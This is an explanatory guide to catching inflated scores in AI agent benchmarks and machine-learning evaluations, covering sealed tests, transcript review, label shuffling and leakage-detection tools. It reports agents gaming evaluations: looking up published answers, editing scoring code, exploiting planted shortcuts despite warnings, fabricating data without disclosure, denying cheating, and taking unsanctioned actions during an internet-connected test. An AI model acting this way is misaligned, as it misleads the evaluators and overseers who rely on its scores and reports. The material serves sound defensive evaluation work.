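Programmers often look things up, so an agent that finds an existing fix may be doing what its user wants. For example, a company that runs an old version of a program may want an agent to find a published repair and apply it, and open web access is right for a test of that job. But if the company wants an agent to fix new bugs in its private code, no published repair exists, and a score that depends on finding one overstates how well the agent will do that job.

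A score can be misleading even when the agent followed every rule and so did nothing wrong. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call a score misleading only when there is evidence that the answer was within reach, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. In one of their cases, the task was to design an efficient sorting procedure, and its description mentioned that the best possible design was public. The agent submitted the published design without any sign of working it out, and got full marks.

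When Kouremetis forbade agents to search for solutions and warned that violations would count as failures, the share of runs with an attempt to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the earlier attempts may have come from unclear instructions. But eight models still had suspect passes, so instructions can't replace a sealed test.

### Sealing a test and reading the transcripts

1. Decide what the score should show, and give the agent matching rules. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the agency admits that some of its own were inconsistent. One banned looking up any additional information about a software weakness, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the program's source code.
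2. Remove later history from the project. Epoch AI deletes everything after the original bug report. If the grader needs the full history, store it elsewhere and restore it only for scoring, because an agent may find files that are merely hidden on its own machine.
3. Block the network by default, and allow only the sites the task needs. A list of banned sites is weaker, since copies of an answer may exist elsewhere. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes blocking GitHub's addresses but warns that more powerful models may find other ways around the test.
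4. Keep the grader and the answers outside the agent's workspace. SWE-bench Verified restores the original test files before scoring, which is why the agents that edited those files in CAISI's runs gained nothing.
5. Run the reference solution in the sealed environment to confirm that the task still works.
6. Have a model read every transcript. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewer models get a list of known forms of cheating, with examples, and the intended solution. Each gives a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5.
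7. Have people check a sample of the transcripts, including some that the model did not flag. Wang and colleagues' detector made no false accusations on one set of questions, but it missed about one in six of the leaks that people had found.
8. After closing a leak, run the task again and review the new passes. Luo and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used could leave the same information available by another.

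Cursor and CAISI disagree about whether to tell a reviewer model if the run passed. Cursor withheld the result, which keeps a pass from influencing the judgement. CAISI supplied it because its reviewers had trouble telling from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded.

Evaluators need to read the transcript because an agent may not admit to cheating when asked. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. The institute's staff manually review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes.

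Reviewers can also disagree about whether a pass is legitimate. Two members of Luo's team labelled 39 transcripts separately and agreed on 34. One was consistently stricter than the other.

### Scoring suspect runs

An evaluator who finds suspect runs can count them as passes, count them as failures or leave them out. This choice can affect the result more than anything else about the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried all three options when estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

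| Treatment of suspect runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as passes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the suspect runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR usually counts such runs as failures, but this makes the score too low if the model could have succeeded without cheating. Under that rule, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-Bench Pro in Cursor's audit, 41 points below its score on the sealed test.

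The best remedy is therefore to block the agent's access to the answers and run the test again. If that is impossible, the evaluator should report how many runs are suspect and the score with and without them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every coding leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro need a further caveat even when the agent can't reach the answers, because OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

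### What sealing costs

Blocking internet access makes a test less like real work. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software, and sometimes to read documentation or look up the factors of large numbers. An agent without these resources may do worse than it would in real work. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but lets agents in its cybersecurity tests install packages and visit certain sites.

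Sixteen of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't run reliably on Epoch AI's systems, usually because their tests need network access or their software versions conflict. Epoch AI leaves these tasks out and expects the effect on scores to be negligible.

Giving agents open internet access during a test risks more than a wrong score. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which agents with internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

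Evaluators can keep tests of ordinary coding mostly realistic by using bugs from code that has never been public. Agents can then search the web as they would in normal use, because the fixes aren't online. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks, so they have to trust the evaluator's answer key and grader.

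## Running tests that expose an inflated score

Some tests can reveal a fault in an evaluation even if nobody suspects it, whereas searching for copies, leaking inputs or a faulty grader finds only the fault someone thought to look for. The developer sets up a situation where they know the correct score in advance, usually chance, and runs the ordinary evaluation. A different score means something is wrong, though it doesn't identify the fault. The tests below are ordered roughly by how long they take, from seconds to days.

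### Predictors that know nothing

The quickest test is to replace the model's predictions with a constant, then with random numbers, and run the usual scoring code. The AUC should be 0.5, and the constant's accuracy should equal the share of cases in the class it predicts. If the code calculates AUC by sorting cases by score, and the test file lists all the positive cases first, a constant can get a perfect AUC because every case ties and the sort keeps the file's order. The same bug would inflate the AUC of a real model with many tied scores, but less visibly.

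For forecasts, the equivalent predictor always predicts no change. In The Gradient's *Why Doesn’t My Model Work?*, Lones cites a review in which this predictor beat Autoformer, a complex neural network designed for forecasting.

A useful comparison for a pretrained network is the same network with random parameters. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested networks pretrained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, by training a simple classifier on their outputs. On 1,187 Korean recordings from people with dementia, mild impairment or neither, a network called REVE had an AUC of 0.570 with its pretrained parameters and 0.667 with random ones. Pretraining did help on seizure detection, where the AUC was 0.793 with pretrained parameters and 0.691 with random ones. The random version scored well above the chance level of 0.5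 on both tasks, so comparing REVE only with chance would have overstated the benefit of pretraining.

### Models given only metadata

The next test is to fit a model to information that should not reveal the outcome, such as row numbers, file names, dates, sites and the number of records per person. A score above chance means the outcome is correlated with how the data were collected. This inflates the real model's score only if that model can infer the same information from its inputs.

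Ay Gul (2026), in *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, used the test to investigate a perfect score. The models used signals from electrodes near the eyes to identify which of nine directions a person was looking in, and the best had an accuracy of 1.000 on people it had not trained on. A model given only the time and order of the recordings got 24.3% right. Always guessing the most common direction would get 20.6% right, so time and order explain very little of the perfect score. A model given only the average horizontal and vertical signals also scored 1.000, and Ay Gul concludes that the task is easy. That is plausible because the signals vary with eye position, but the result would look the same if earlier processing had written the target's position into them.

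A study's published summary is sometimes enough for a rough version of the test. In *Explainable Rhythm-Resolved EEG for Retrospective Comparison of Psychiatric-Service Adults*, Yildirim, Tasci and colleagues (2026) compared 44 people from a psychiatry service who had recorded violent offences with 51 people who had no clinical diagnosis. Their model classified 93 of the 95 people correctly, but the psychiatric group was 14 years older on average. Assuming ages in each group are normally distributed with the published means and standard deviations, age alone would have an AUC of about 0.86. Age was not an input to the model, but it affects EEG. The groups also differed in the number of usable recordings per person, and everyone with fewer than 28 was in the psychiatric group. Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge both differences and do not claim that the model detects violence.

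### A classifier for training and test rows

A developer can also check whether the training and test sets differ by training a classifier to tell them apart. The developer labels each row "training" or "test", removes the outcome and cross-validates the classifier. Statisticians use the same idea to compare two samples, and *A label-efficient two-sample test* (2021) notes that the classifier should be wrong about half the time if the samples do not differ. AUC is easier to interpret than the error rate here, because the training set is usually larger than the test set.

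| How the developer split the data | AUC near 0.5 | AUC well above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Expected | Something marks the rows, such as a row number or different preparation of the two sets |
| By date | Surprising if a date is among the inputs, so check that the split worked | Expected; see which inputs changed |
| By hospital | The hospitals' data look alike | Expected; see whether equipment or patients differ |

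A result near 0.5 does not rule out copied rows, since sets that share rows look alike. A false alarm can occur if the developer split the data by patient, because the classifier can learn which set a patient is in from some of that patient's rows and use this to place the rest. Its own folds must therefore also keep each patient's rows together. Artificial cases from oversampling can also cause a false alarm because they belong only in the training set, so the developer should leave them out of this test.

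The method also works on merged data, with the source as the label. Zare trained classifiers to distinguish the Korean recordings from a Western collection. The classifiers reached an AUC of 1.000 with each of the five networks, and about 0.5 when Zare shuffled the source labels. Zare notes that this does not show whether equipment, processing or people made the sources distinguishable. Whatever the cause, if one collection had supplied all the dementia cases, a model could have used the source as a shortcut to identify them.

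### Shuffling the labels

The label-shuffling test covers more of the pipeline than any of these. The developer reassigns the outcomes at random, so that nothing can genuinely predict them, and repeats the whole evaluation:

1. Shuffle the outcome column in the raw data, before any step reads it.
2. Rerun everything that produced the reported score, including preparation, tuning and the rule for choosing which score to report.
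3. Do this 20 to 50 times with new shuffles, and average the scores.
4. Compare the average with chance.

*Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* describes a thorough test. Researchers shuffled the diagnoses 1,000 times, and each time they ranked the brain regions, selected the best ones and retrained the model.

Shuffling only part of the data weakens the test. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who do not program, recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining. This won't expose the error if the developer has already selected inputs using everyone's real outcomes, including those in the test set. A model trained on shuffled labels learns nothing useful, so it still scores about 0.5 on the real test labels.

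With P positive and N negative cases, the standard error of a chance AUC is √((P + N + 1) / (12PN)). For 100 of each, that is 0.041. A sound pipeline would reach 0.58 in about one shuffle in 40, so a single shuffled run at 0.58 is weak evidence of a fault. The average of 50 shuffles has a standard error of 0.006, so an average of 0.58 is almost 14 standard errors above chance and points to a fault. Testing 20 unrelated models on these 200 cases and reporting the best score would produce about the same average.

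The formula assumes that the cases are independent. In one of Zare's tests, 11,267 stretches of EEG came from only 59 people. When Zare shuffled the diagnoses by person, the AUC varied with a standard deviation of 0.09. The formula gives 0.005 for 11,267 cases and 0.08 for 59, so the relevant sample size is the number of people. Measuring the spread from the shuffled runs themselves is safer. An average slightly below 0.5 is normal in cross-validation, because of the same effect seen in Varma and Simon's random data.

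*Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* reports an AUC of about 0.55 after shuffling and cites this as evidence against leakage. A single run could easily reach 0.55 by luck. But with 200 patients, an average of 0.55 over 50 shuffles would be more than eight standard errors above chance, which is evidence of a fault.

### Shuffles that test something else

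Researchers more often shuffle labels to check whether a model's real score could be due to luck. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) describes the usual method, which compares the real score with the scores from shuffled labels to get a p-value. In Zare's seizure test, none of 100 shuffled runs reached the real AUC of 0.793. Counting the real run as one of 101 gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.0099.

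A leaky model can easily pass a permutation test. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) built two models of ovarian cancer survival, one deliberately leaky and one sound, using 2,015 samples from 14 studies. The leaky model had an AUC of 0.810 and the sound one had an AUC of 0.610, but both had a p-value of 0.002. Korkmaz used a quick version of the test that keeps the model's predictions and shuffles the outcomes against them. This version doesn't rerun the pipeline, so the shuffled scores centre on 0.5 whatever flaws the pipeline has.

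In Korkmaz's simulations, the quick test also gave a significant result in 84% of runs that had real signal and no leak. A significant result therefore shows that a model predicts something, but does not show whether the prediction is legitimate. The R package *bioLeak* retrains the model for each shuffle by default, but Korkmaz used the quick test because retraining would have taken over 100 hours instead of 75 minutes.

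Retraining can be faster if some steps never use the outcomes, because the developer can run those steps once and reuse the results. In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) cut one shuffling test from almost 11 hours to about 23 minutes by first learning to summarise the images without labels. This changes the model, so the score on the unshuffled labels has to come from the same shortened procedure.

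### What shuffling catches

Shuffling the outcomes catches steps that use test outcomes, because those steps fit shuffled outcomes as easily as real ones. If a developer selects inputs using all the labels, some of the selected inputs will happen to match the shuffled labels of the test cases too, as in Ambroise and McLachlan's experiment with shuffled cancer data. With target encoding, each row's encoded value still contains that row's shuffled outcome. With oversampling before the split, an artificial case has the same shuffled outcome as the real case it resembles, and one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

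Shuffling the labels also catches some faults in how results are selected and scored. If a developer reports the best of many test scores, the average score on shuffled data stays above chance, because the best of many chance scores is usually above 0.5. Shuffling also exposes a lenient scoring rule, such as the gzip classifier's, which accepts either of two neighbours' labels. With two equally common classes, that rule would give about 75% on shuffled data instead of 50%.

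Replacing the inputs with noise can also expose an inflated score. Yildirim and colleagues used everyone's group label to select 352 of 9,216 EEG measurements before holding anyone out. When they ran the same procedure on random numbers arranged like their real data, its accuracy was 96% to 97%. A version that repeated the selection for each held-out person, without that person's data, scored 44% to 53%.

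The real data had given about 94%, lower than the score on noise. This is probably because real EEG measurements are correlated, which leaves fewer independent chances to fit the labels by luck. The simulation therefore does not show how much of the 94% came from selection. Yildirim and colleagues say only a fully nested analysis of the real data could separate the effect of selection from real signal.

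### What shuffling misses

A chance score after shuffling the outcomes doesn't show whether the inputs are fair. A column that records the real outcome can't help the model predict the shuffled one. Shuffling also breaks the link between the diagnosis and a hospital's markings, so the test misses shortcuts of that kind. It misses training on later records too, because the dates are no longer related to the outcome. Problems with scaling and other steps that ignore the outcome usually go undetected as well.

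To detect leakage from copies and repeat visits, the developer has to shuffle labels by patient, so that all of a patient's scans get the same random label. If the patient is in both the training and test sets, a model that identifies the patient can then reproduce the label from training and score far above chance. Shuffling row by row would miss this leakage because two scans of the same patient would get unrelated labels. Shuffling by patient works only when every row from a patient had the same outcome before shuffling.

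Wadduwage and colleagues used this method on images of bacteria from ten strains, five in each of two antibiotic-resistance classes. A model predicted the class with 72% accuracy. There are 252 ways to divide ten strains into two labelled groups of five, and the model did at least as well with 31% of them. The 72% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the images reveal resistance.

For another kind of resistance, there were only five strains, two resistant and three not. One model had 80% accuracy, but it scored at least that high in eight of the ten possible arrangements of the labels. The test could not have supported the model whatever the result, because the smallest possible p-value with five strains split this way was 0.1.

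A high score after shuffling labels by group is a problem only if the model is claimed to work on new groups. In one demonstration, a network separated handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 with over 98% accuracy, and it did at least as well with more than nine in ten of the other ways to divide the digits. These high scores are harmless if the system will only classify these ten digits.

### Planting errors

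A check that never raises an alarm may simply not work. The developer can find out by planting a fault and seeing whether the check catches it. Ghani and colleagues have called for leakage tests that work like unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers run whenever they change their code, and planted faults are a good way to build them. For example:

- Add a column that contains the outcome plus some random noise. The single-input check should flag it.
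- Copy 10% of the test rows into the training set. The search for copies should list them.
- Select inputs using all the labels. The average score on shuffled labels should rise.

*Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome* describes running the analysis both correctly and with the third of these errors, to measure how much the error would have raised the score.

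Planted errors can reveal that a check is too lax. Korkmaz planted four kinds of leak in data with no real signal. A scan of single inputs caught one kind every time but never caught the other three. A scan of all the inputs together flagged 74% of the leaky runs and 6% of the clean ones. The 74% is close to the best possible rate, because one of the four leaks carried no information in those data. In the ovarian cancer data, a planted copy of the outcome with heavy noise had an AUC of 0.77. The single-input scan missed it because its threshold was equivalent to an AUC of 0.95, but the combined scan caught it.

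The developer should also test the pipeline on data with a real signal added, because a broken pipeline that always gives chance results would pass every shuffling test. Yildirim and colleagues shifted 50 of their simulated measurements by half a standard deviation in one group and confirmed that the nested version could find the difference.

Flipping some of the labels can reveal whether a model had access to the test labels. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes this test on AI systems that carry out research automatically. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in an artificial task. With 20% flipped, even a perfect model should score about 80%, so a much higher score suggests that the system used the test labels. A model that is normally right 97% of the time on a two-class task should score 0.97 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.20, or about 78%, when 20% of the test labels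 are flipped.

### Rewriting the evaluation

The test that takes the most work is to have someone else rewrite the evaluation from a description, without seeing the original code. If the two scores differ, the two people can compare the rows in each fold, then the selected inputs, the predictions and the final calculation, and look for the cause at the first step that doesn't match.

The rewrite should start as close to the raw data as possible. An independent check of Yildirim and colleagues' results started from the saved predictions and reproduced all the counts of right and wrong classifications. This confirmed the arithmetic, but it could not have revealed that the measurements had been selected using data from the test participants. A rewrite can also repeat a mistake in the description, such as an instruction to select inputs before splitting the data.

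### Which test catches which fault

The table is for conventional models that the developer can retrain. Testing language models requires contamination probes, and testing graders requires answers whose correct marks are known.

| Fault | Random predictor | Metadata only | Training-or-test classifier | Labels shuffled by row | Labels shuffled by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input selection or target encoding with all labels | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
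| Oversampling before the split | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting the best of many test scores | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lenient scoring | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One person's rows on both sides | No | Yes, if it includes the person's identifier | No | No | Yes |
| Site or machine as a shortcut | No | Yes, if it includes the site | No | No | No |
| Training on later records | No | Sometimes | Yes, if it includes the date | No | No |
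| Different preparation of training and test rows | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| An input that records the outcome | No | No | No | No | No |

No test in the table catches an input that records the outcome, so the single-input and removal checks are still necessary. An independent rewrite could catch any of the other faults, but only if its author does not make the same mistake.

### Tracing a suspicious score

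Once a test fails, the developer should change one step at a time to see which one matters. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) does this with a popular data set for predicting which customers will leave a telephone company. It keeps the faulty order of steps but replaces SMOTE with class weights, which make rare cases count for more without creating new ones. The inflation appeared only with SMOTE, so the artificial cases it creates were the cause.

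A near-perfect score can come from the choice of inputs rather than from leakage in the preparation. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) investigates such scores for detecting kidney disease. Preparing all the rows together changed average accuracy by less than 0.006, and choosing the model without nesting added about 0.01. The scores were high mainly because the inputs included blood and urine results closely related to the diagnosis.

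Suppose a team uses a model to predict which of 200 cancer patients will relapse within a year, and 100 of them do. The inputs are hospital records and 3,000 protein levels from each of three blood samples per patient. The model's AUC is 0.97, while earlier work reached 0.75.

1. The team scores a constant and gets 0.50. A separate script calculates 0.97 from the saved predictions. The scoring code seems sound, so the team turns to the pipeline.
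2. Over 20 shuffles by row, the AUC averages 0.71, so some step must be using test outcomes. The team finds that the code selects 50 proteins before the split, and moves the selection inside the folds. The shuffled average falls to 0.50 and the real AUC to 0.93, which is still far above earlier work.
3. Shuffling by patient gives an average of 0.84, so the model is recognising patients. The team had split the data by blood sample. After a split by patient, the shuffled average is 0.50 and the real AUC is 0.88.
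4. Both kinds of shuffle now give chance, so the team looks for faults that shuffling misses. A model given only the clinic and the date has an AUC of 0.56, which could be luck with 200 patients. The team moves on to the inputs.
5. One input, the number of scans ordered, has an AUC of 0.84 by itself. Without it, the model's AUC is 0.77. A nurse explains that doctors order extra scans when they suspect a relapse. The model is supposed to give a warning before then, so the team drops the input.
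6. The AUC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the lead over earlier work has shrunk from 0.22 to 0.02 and could be due to chance. The team reports 0.77 and does not claim an improvement.

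## Reviewing the work and trying the model before deployment

Developers cannot catch every error by testing on the original data, so an evaluation also needs outside reviewers and new cases. Reviewers can start with software that analyzes the code.

### Programs that look for leakage in code

A code-analysis tool looks for leakage without running the program. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built one for Jupyter notebooks, the documents of code, results and notes in which data scientists do much of their work. Suppose a notebook contains these lines:

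```
scaler.fit(X)
X_scaled = scaler.transform(X)
train, test = split(X_scaled)
model.fit(train)
model.score(test)
```

The tool has a list of what common library functions do. `scaler.fit` combines information from many rows, while `scaler.transform` changes each row separately. The tool traces the data used in the last two lines back to its source. The training and test sets both come from X, and the training rows depend on a calculation that used all of X, including the test rows, so the tool reports a leak. It also reports training and test sets that share rows, and notebooks that never score a model on data they use only once.

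To measure the tool's accuracy, Yang and colleagues labelled 100 random notebooks by hand, and had to correct their labels on seven. The tool could read 94 of the notebooks. It raised 41 warnings, 40 of them correct, and missed 19 of the 59 real problems.

They then ran it on 107,603 public notebooks from September 2021. It flagged 29.6% of the notebooks, and 16.2% of the tutorials among them. The true share may be higher, since they had found leakage in 40 of the 100 notebooks they checked by hand. But probably far fewer notebooks had badly inflated scores, because accuracy often hardly changed in those where the team tried to measure the effect.

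In *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (2025), Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković describe a tool that also tracks which rows and columns each variable contains. It raised 27 alarms on 2,111 Kaggle notebooks. Four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of the alarms correct, a precision of 93%. Those 25 came from at most 16 notebooks, less than 1% of the total. Yang and colleagues' tool had flagged about 56% of the Kaggle notebooks they tried it on, counting only faulty data preparation.

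The two teams used different notebooks, but the newer tool probably missed many leaks because it followed sequences of at most five cells (blocks of code), and the average notebook had 24. Urban and colleagues did not measure how many leaks it missed. A correct alarm can also concern a trivial leak. In one notebook, the programmer had added 1 to the end of the training range, which put a single row in both sets.

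Two other 2025 tools make Yang and colleagues' analysis available inside popular code editors. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) describes one for PyCharm, tried with eight volunteers, and *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for VS Code, tried with three. Neither team retested the accuracy of the analysis. Both tools also suggest repairs. If a notebook reuses a test set, the PyCharm version gives each use a new variable name and leaves a note for the developer to load new data. The repair works only if the developer then loads different cases.

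None of these tools takes into account what a column means. AlOmar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts people's yearly salary from inputs that include their monthly salary, which the software treats as an ordinary column of numbers. The tools also can't detect that two rows come from the same patient, or that a developer ran one cell 20 times with different settings and kept only the last version. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (Meijer, Sandahl and Varró, 2026) analyzes the code together with characteristics of the data, which can reveal faults such as unscaled inputs to a model that needs scaled ones.

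### Checklists

A written record makes the developer address questions that code analysis can't answer, before a reviewer has to ask them. Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet has 21 questions based on their eight types of leakage. Researchers have to answer with arguments instead of ticking boxes, explaining, for example, why each input would be available when the model is used.

Nineteen researchers from several fields drew up the REFORMS checklist (2024). Its 32 questions cover the goal of the study, data quality, data preparation, modelling, leakage, metrics and the limits of the claim. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for clinical prediction models. Its 27 items cover where the patients came from, how the researchers defined the outcome and inputs, chose the sample size and handled missing data, and how well the model performed. It is a guide to reporting, so a paper can follow it completely and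 still describe a faulty evaluation.

The evidence that checklists change practice is weak. On their Princeton University page, Kapoor and Narayanan say that info sheets would have revealed the errors in all four faulty civil war studies. But they had designed the sheets and already knew the errors, so this doesn't show that the original researchers would have caught them. They also acknowledge that info sheets can't stop anyone from making false claims, and that a reviewer can verify the answers only by rerunning the analysis. A stronger test would be to give the sheets to randomly chosen research teams and compare their error rates with those of other teams.

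Another safeguard, scikit-learn's pipelines, gives reason for caution. Pipelines prevent leaks during data preparation when developers use them correctly, but only 5.5% of the notebooks in Yang and colleagues' survey used them. Of those, 18.1% still had this kind of leak, often because the developer had left part of the preparation outside the pipeline.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now run experiments and write papers, and they can make the same mistakes as people. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen the answers in training.

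Neither system trained on the test data. But in four of 20 runs of the label-flipping test described earlier, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy of 97% to 100%, well above the limit of 70% or 80%. The system had used a subset of the supplied data or made up its own data, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

The systems chose metrics arbitrarily, but the researchers found no sign that the systems favored the more flattering one. When the instructions listed two equally suitable metrics in one order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs, but it usually reported both when the order was reversed.

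Both systems selected results by their test scores. Each had to choose the best of five versions of a project. The researchers then had the systems choose again after reversing the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test score.

| System and test scores | Chose the version best on training and validation | Chose the version worst on training and validation |
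|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same versions both times.

A language model could not reliably find these faults by reading the papers alone. The researchers gave it 200 projects for each type of fault. Half of the projects were faulty, some because the researchers had planted the fault. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the code and the logs of every step, it was right 74% of the time, and its accuracy on data leakage rose from 46% to 80%.

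Even with the logs and code, the reviewer wrongly accused 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were faulty, only about 22% of its accusations would be right, so a person would have to check them. AI reviewers also miss errors. In an example from *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a report had dropped a warning that the same validation set was used both to choose the model and to do the final evaluation, and none of three AI auditors noticed. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that releasing the code and data does not by itself expose leakage or unreported tuning.

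More recent agents do exploit leaks in the data. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one task, the same users appeared in the training and public test sets. AI judges found that the agents' final models exploited the shortcut in 57% of runs.

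In half of the runs, the agents' instructions asked for a high score and did not mention shortcuts, so some of these runs are hard to call cheating. But in the other half, the instructions warned against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54%. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, every model judged to have exploited the shortcut did worse on the hidden test set, typically by a wide margin.

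Agents can also change the scoring code. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), Atinafu and Cohen report that agents based on two older language models did so in exactly half of ordinary runs and never tried to read the test data. Each of two agent designs accounted for half the runs, so one design may have done all the tampering. Scoring with a protected copy of the code prevented the changes from affecting the result. In scripted attacks, the protected copy did not stop the agent from training on test data, so the test files need separate protection.

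### External validation and silent trials

External validation means testing a finished model on data from another place, time or team. The developer has to settle the model, its cut-off and the preparation of its inputs beforehand, because adjusting any of them afterwards would make the new data part of the tuning rather than an independent test. A good result at a second hospital is also limited evidence, since the model may rely on a shortcut that works at both hospitals.

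External data are usually old records, which staff may have completed or corrected since. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the model on live cases and storing its predictions, which nobody acts on. Any input that staff fill in only after the outcome will be empty when the model runs, so a model that relied on it will do worse than in testing. The live data will still include inputs that record a doctor's suspicion, as antibiotic orders did for the Epic sepsis model, so the evaluator also has to score the predictions made before any such order.

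The predictions have to stay hidden because acting on them changes the outcomes. If a nurse responds to a correct warning and prevents a fall, the warning will look like a false alarm in the record.

A silent trial needs a fixed end date and a stored record of each prediction, with its time, inputs and model version. It should also count cases where the model failed to produce a prediction. The evaluator then has to wait for the outcomes, which can take a year or more for a model that predicts cancer relapse. The trial can't show whether people will make better decisions with the model. That requires a further study in which they use it.

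### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose a developer reports an accuracy of 0.80, and the evaluator wants to find out whether it is really 0.75. With n independent cases, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / n), or 0.40/√n, if the true accuracy is 0.80, and 0.433/√n if it is 0.75. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the lower accuracy, the gap of 0.05 has to equal 1.96 standard errors of the first kind plus 0.84 of the second:

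0.05 = (1.96 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.433) / √n

√n is then about 23, so the trial needs about 530 cases. With 100 cases, the 95% interval around a measured accuracy of 0.75 would run from about 0.67 to 0.83, which includes both values.

The number depends on what the evaluator is comparing.

| Comparison | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One model against a fixed figure of 0.80 | About 530 |
| Two models on the same cases, if exactly one is right on 15% of them | About 470 |
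| Accuracy at two hospitals, with different patients | About 1,090 at each |

The last row also applies when the original 0.80 comes from a test set of similar size, because that figure has its own chance error. For a rare outcome, the number of positive cases determines whether the trial is large enough. If 5% of patients have the disease, the trial needs about 530 patients with the disease to tell a recall of 0.80 from 0.75, so it needs about 10,600 patients in total.

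### Inflation or a real change

If a model scores 0.80 in testing and 0.75 in a trial at a new hospital, and the trial was large enough to rule out chance alone as the cause, the original score may have been inflated or the patients may differ. The most direct way to find out is to fix the evaluation and rerun it on the original data. If the model then scores 0.77, inflation accounts for 0.03 of the 0.05 drop, and the other 0.02 comes from differences between the hospitals or from chance.

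If nobody finds a fault, the evaluator can test the model on unused cases from the original hospital and period. A score near 0.80 there suggests that the new hospital is different, while a score near 0.75 suggests that the original score was inflated.

The evaluator should also compare similar patients at the two hospitals. Suppose the model is right for 90% of mild cases and 60% of severe ones. If two-thirds of the original patients had mild disease, the model's accuracy there was 80%. At a new hospital where only half are mild, it will be 75%, although the model is just as good for each kind of patient. If accuracy falls within both groups, the mix of mild and severe cases doesn't fully explain the drop.

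Another option is to train a new model on the new hospital's data with the same method and evaluate it correctly. If it reaches 0.80, the task is no harder there, and the original model relied on patterns that don't hold there. If it reaches only 0.75, the cases there may be harder, or the original score may have been too high.

The timing of a performance drop can also help identify its cause. If validation results were inflated, performance in a silent trial is lower than reported from the first day, while a gradual change in the population usually lowers it over months.

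### A release rule

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in prediction contests an independent organiser holds the test data, whereas most scientists have the whole data set while they build their models. Yang and colleagues recommend that a company outsourcing a model also keep the test data from its developers. The evaluator then has to know the data well enough to split them properly, and has to run the model on the evaluator's own computers so that the test cases don't leak. A small team may not be able to afford an outside evaluator, but it can at least give the test set to a colleague who isn't working on the model.

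A workable rule has five parts:

1. The evaluator holds the test set and the scoring code. Developers, and any AI agents they use, have access only to the training and validation data.
2. Before anyone opens the test set, the developers and the evaluator write down the main metric and the lowest acceptable result. They might require the lower end of the 95% interval to be at least 0.75. A score of 0.80 on 530 cases would pass, with an interval of 0.77 to 0.83, but the same score on 100 cases would not, because the interval would start at 0.72.
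3. The evaluator blocks the release if the model misses that standard in the test or the silent trial, if the average score on shuffled labels is clearly above chance, or if nobody can explain when an important input becomes available. Missing code or logs also block it, especially if an agent did the work.
4. The evaluator scores the model once. If it fails and the developers change it, the next version needs new test cases.
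5. A named person is responsible for corrections. If someone finds an error after release, that person publishes the old figure, the corrected one and the cause wherever the original appeared, and tells the model's users. If the corrected result is below the standard, the organisation stops using the model until a new version passes.
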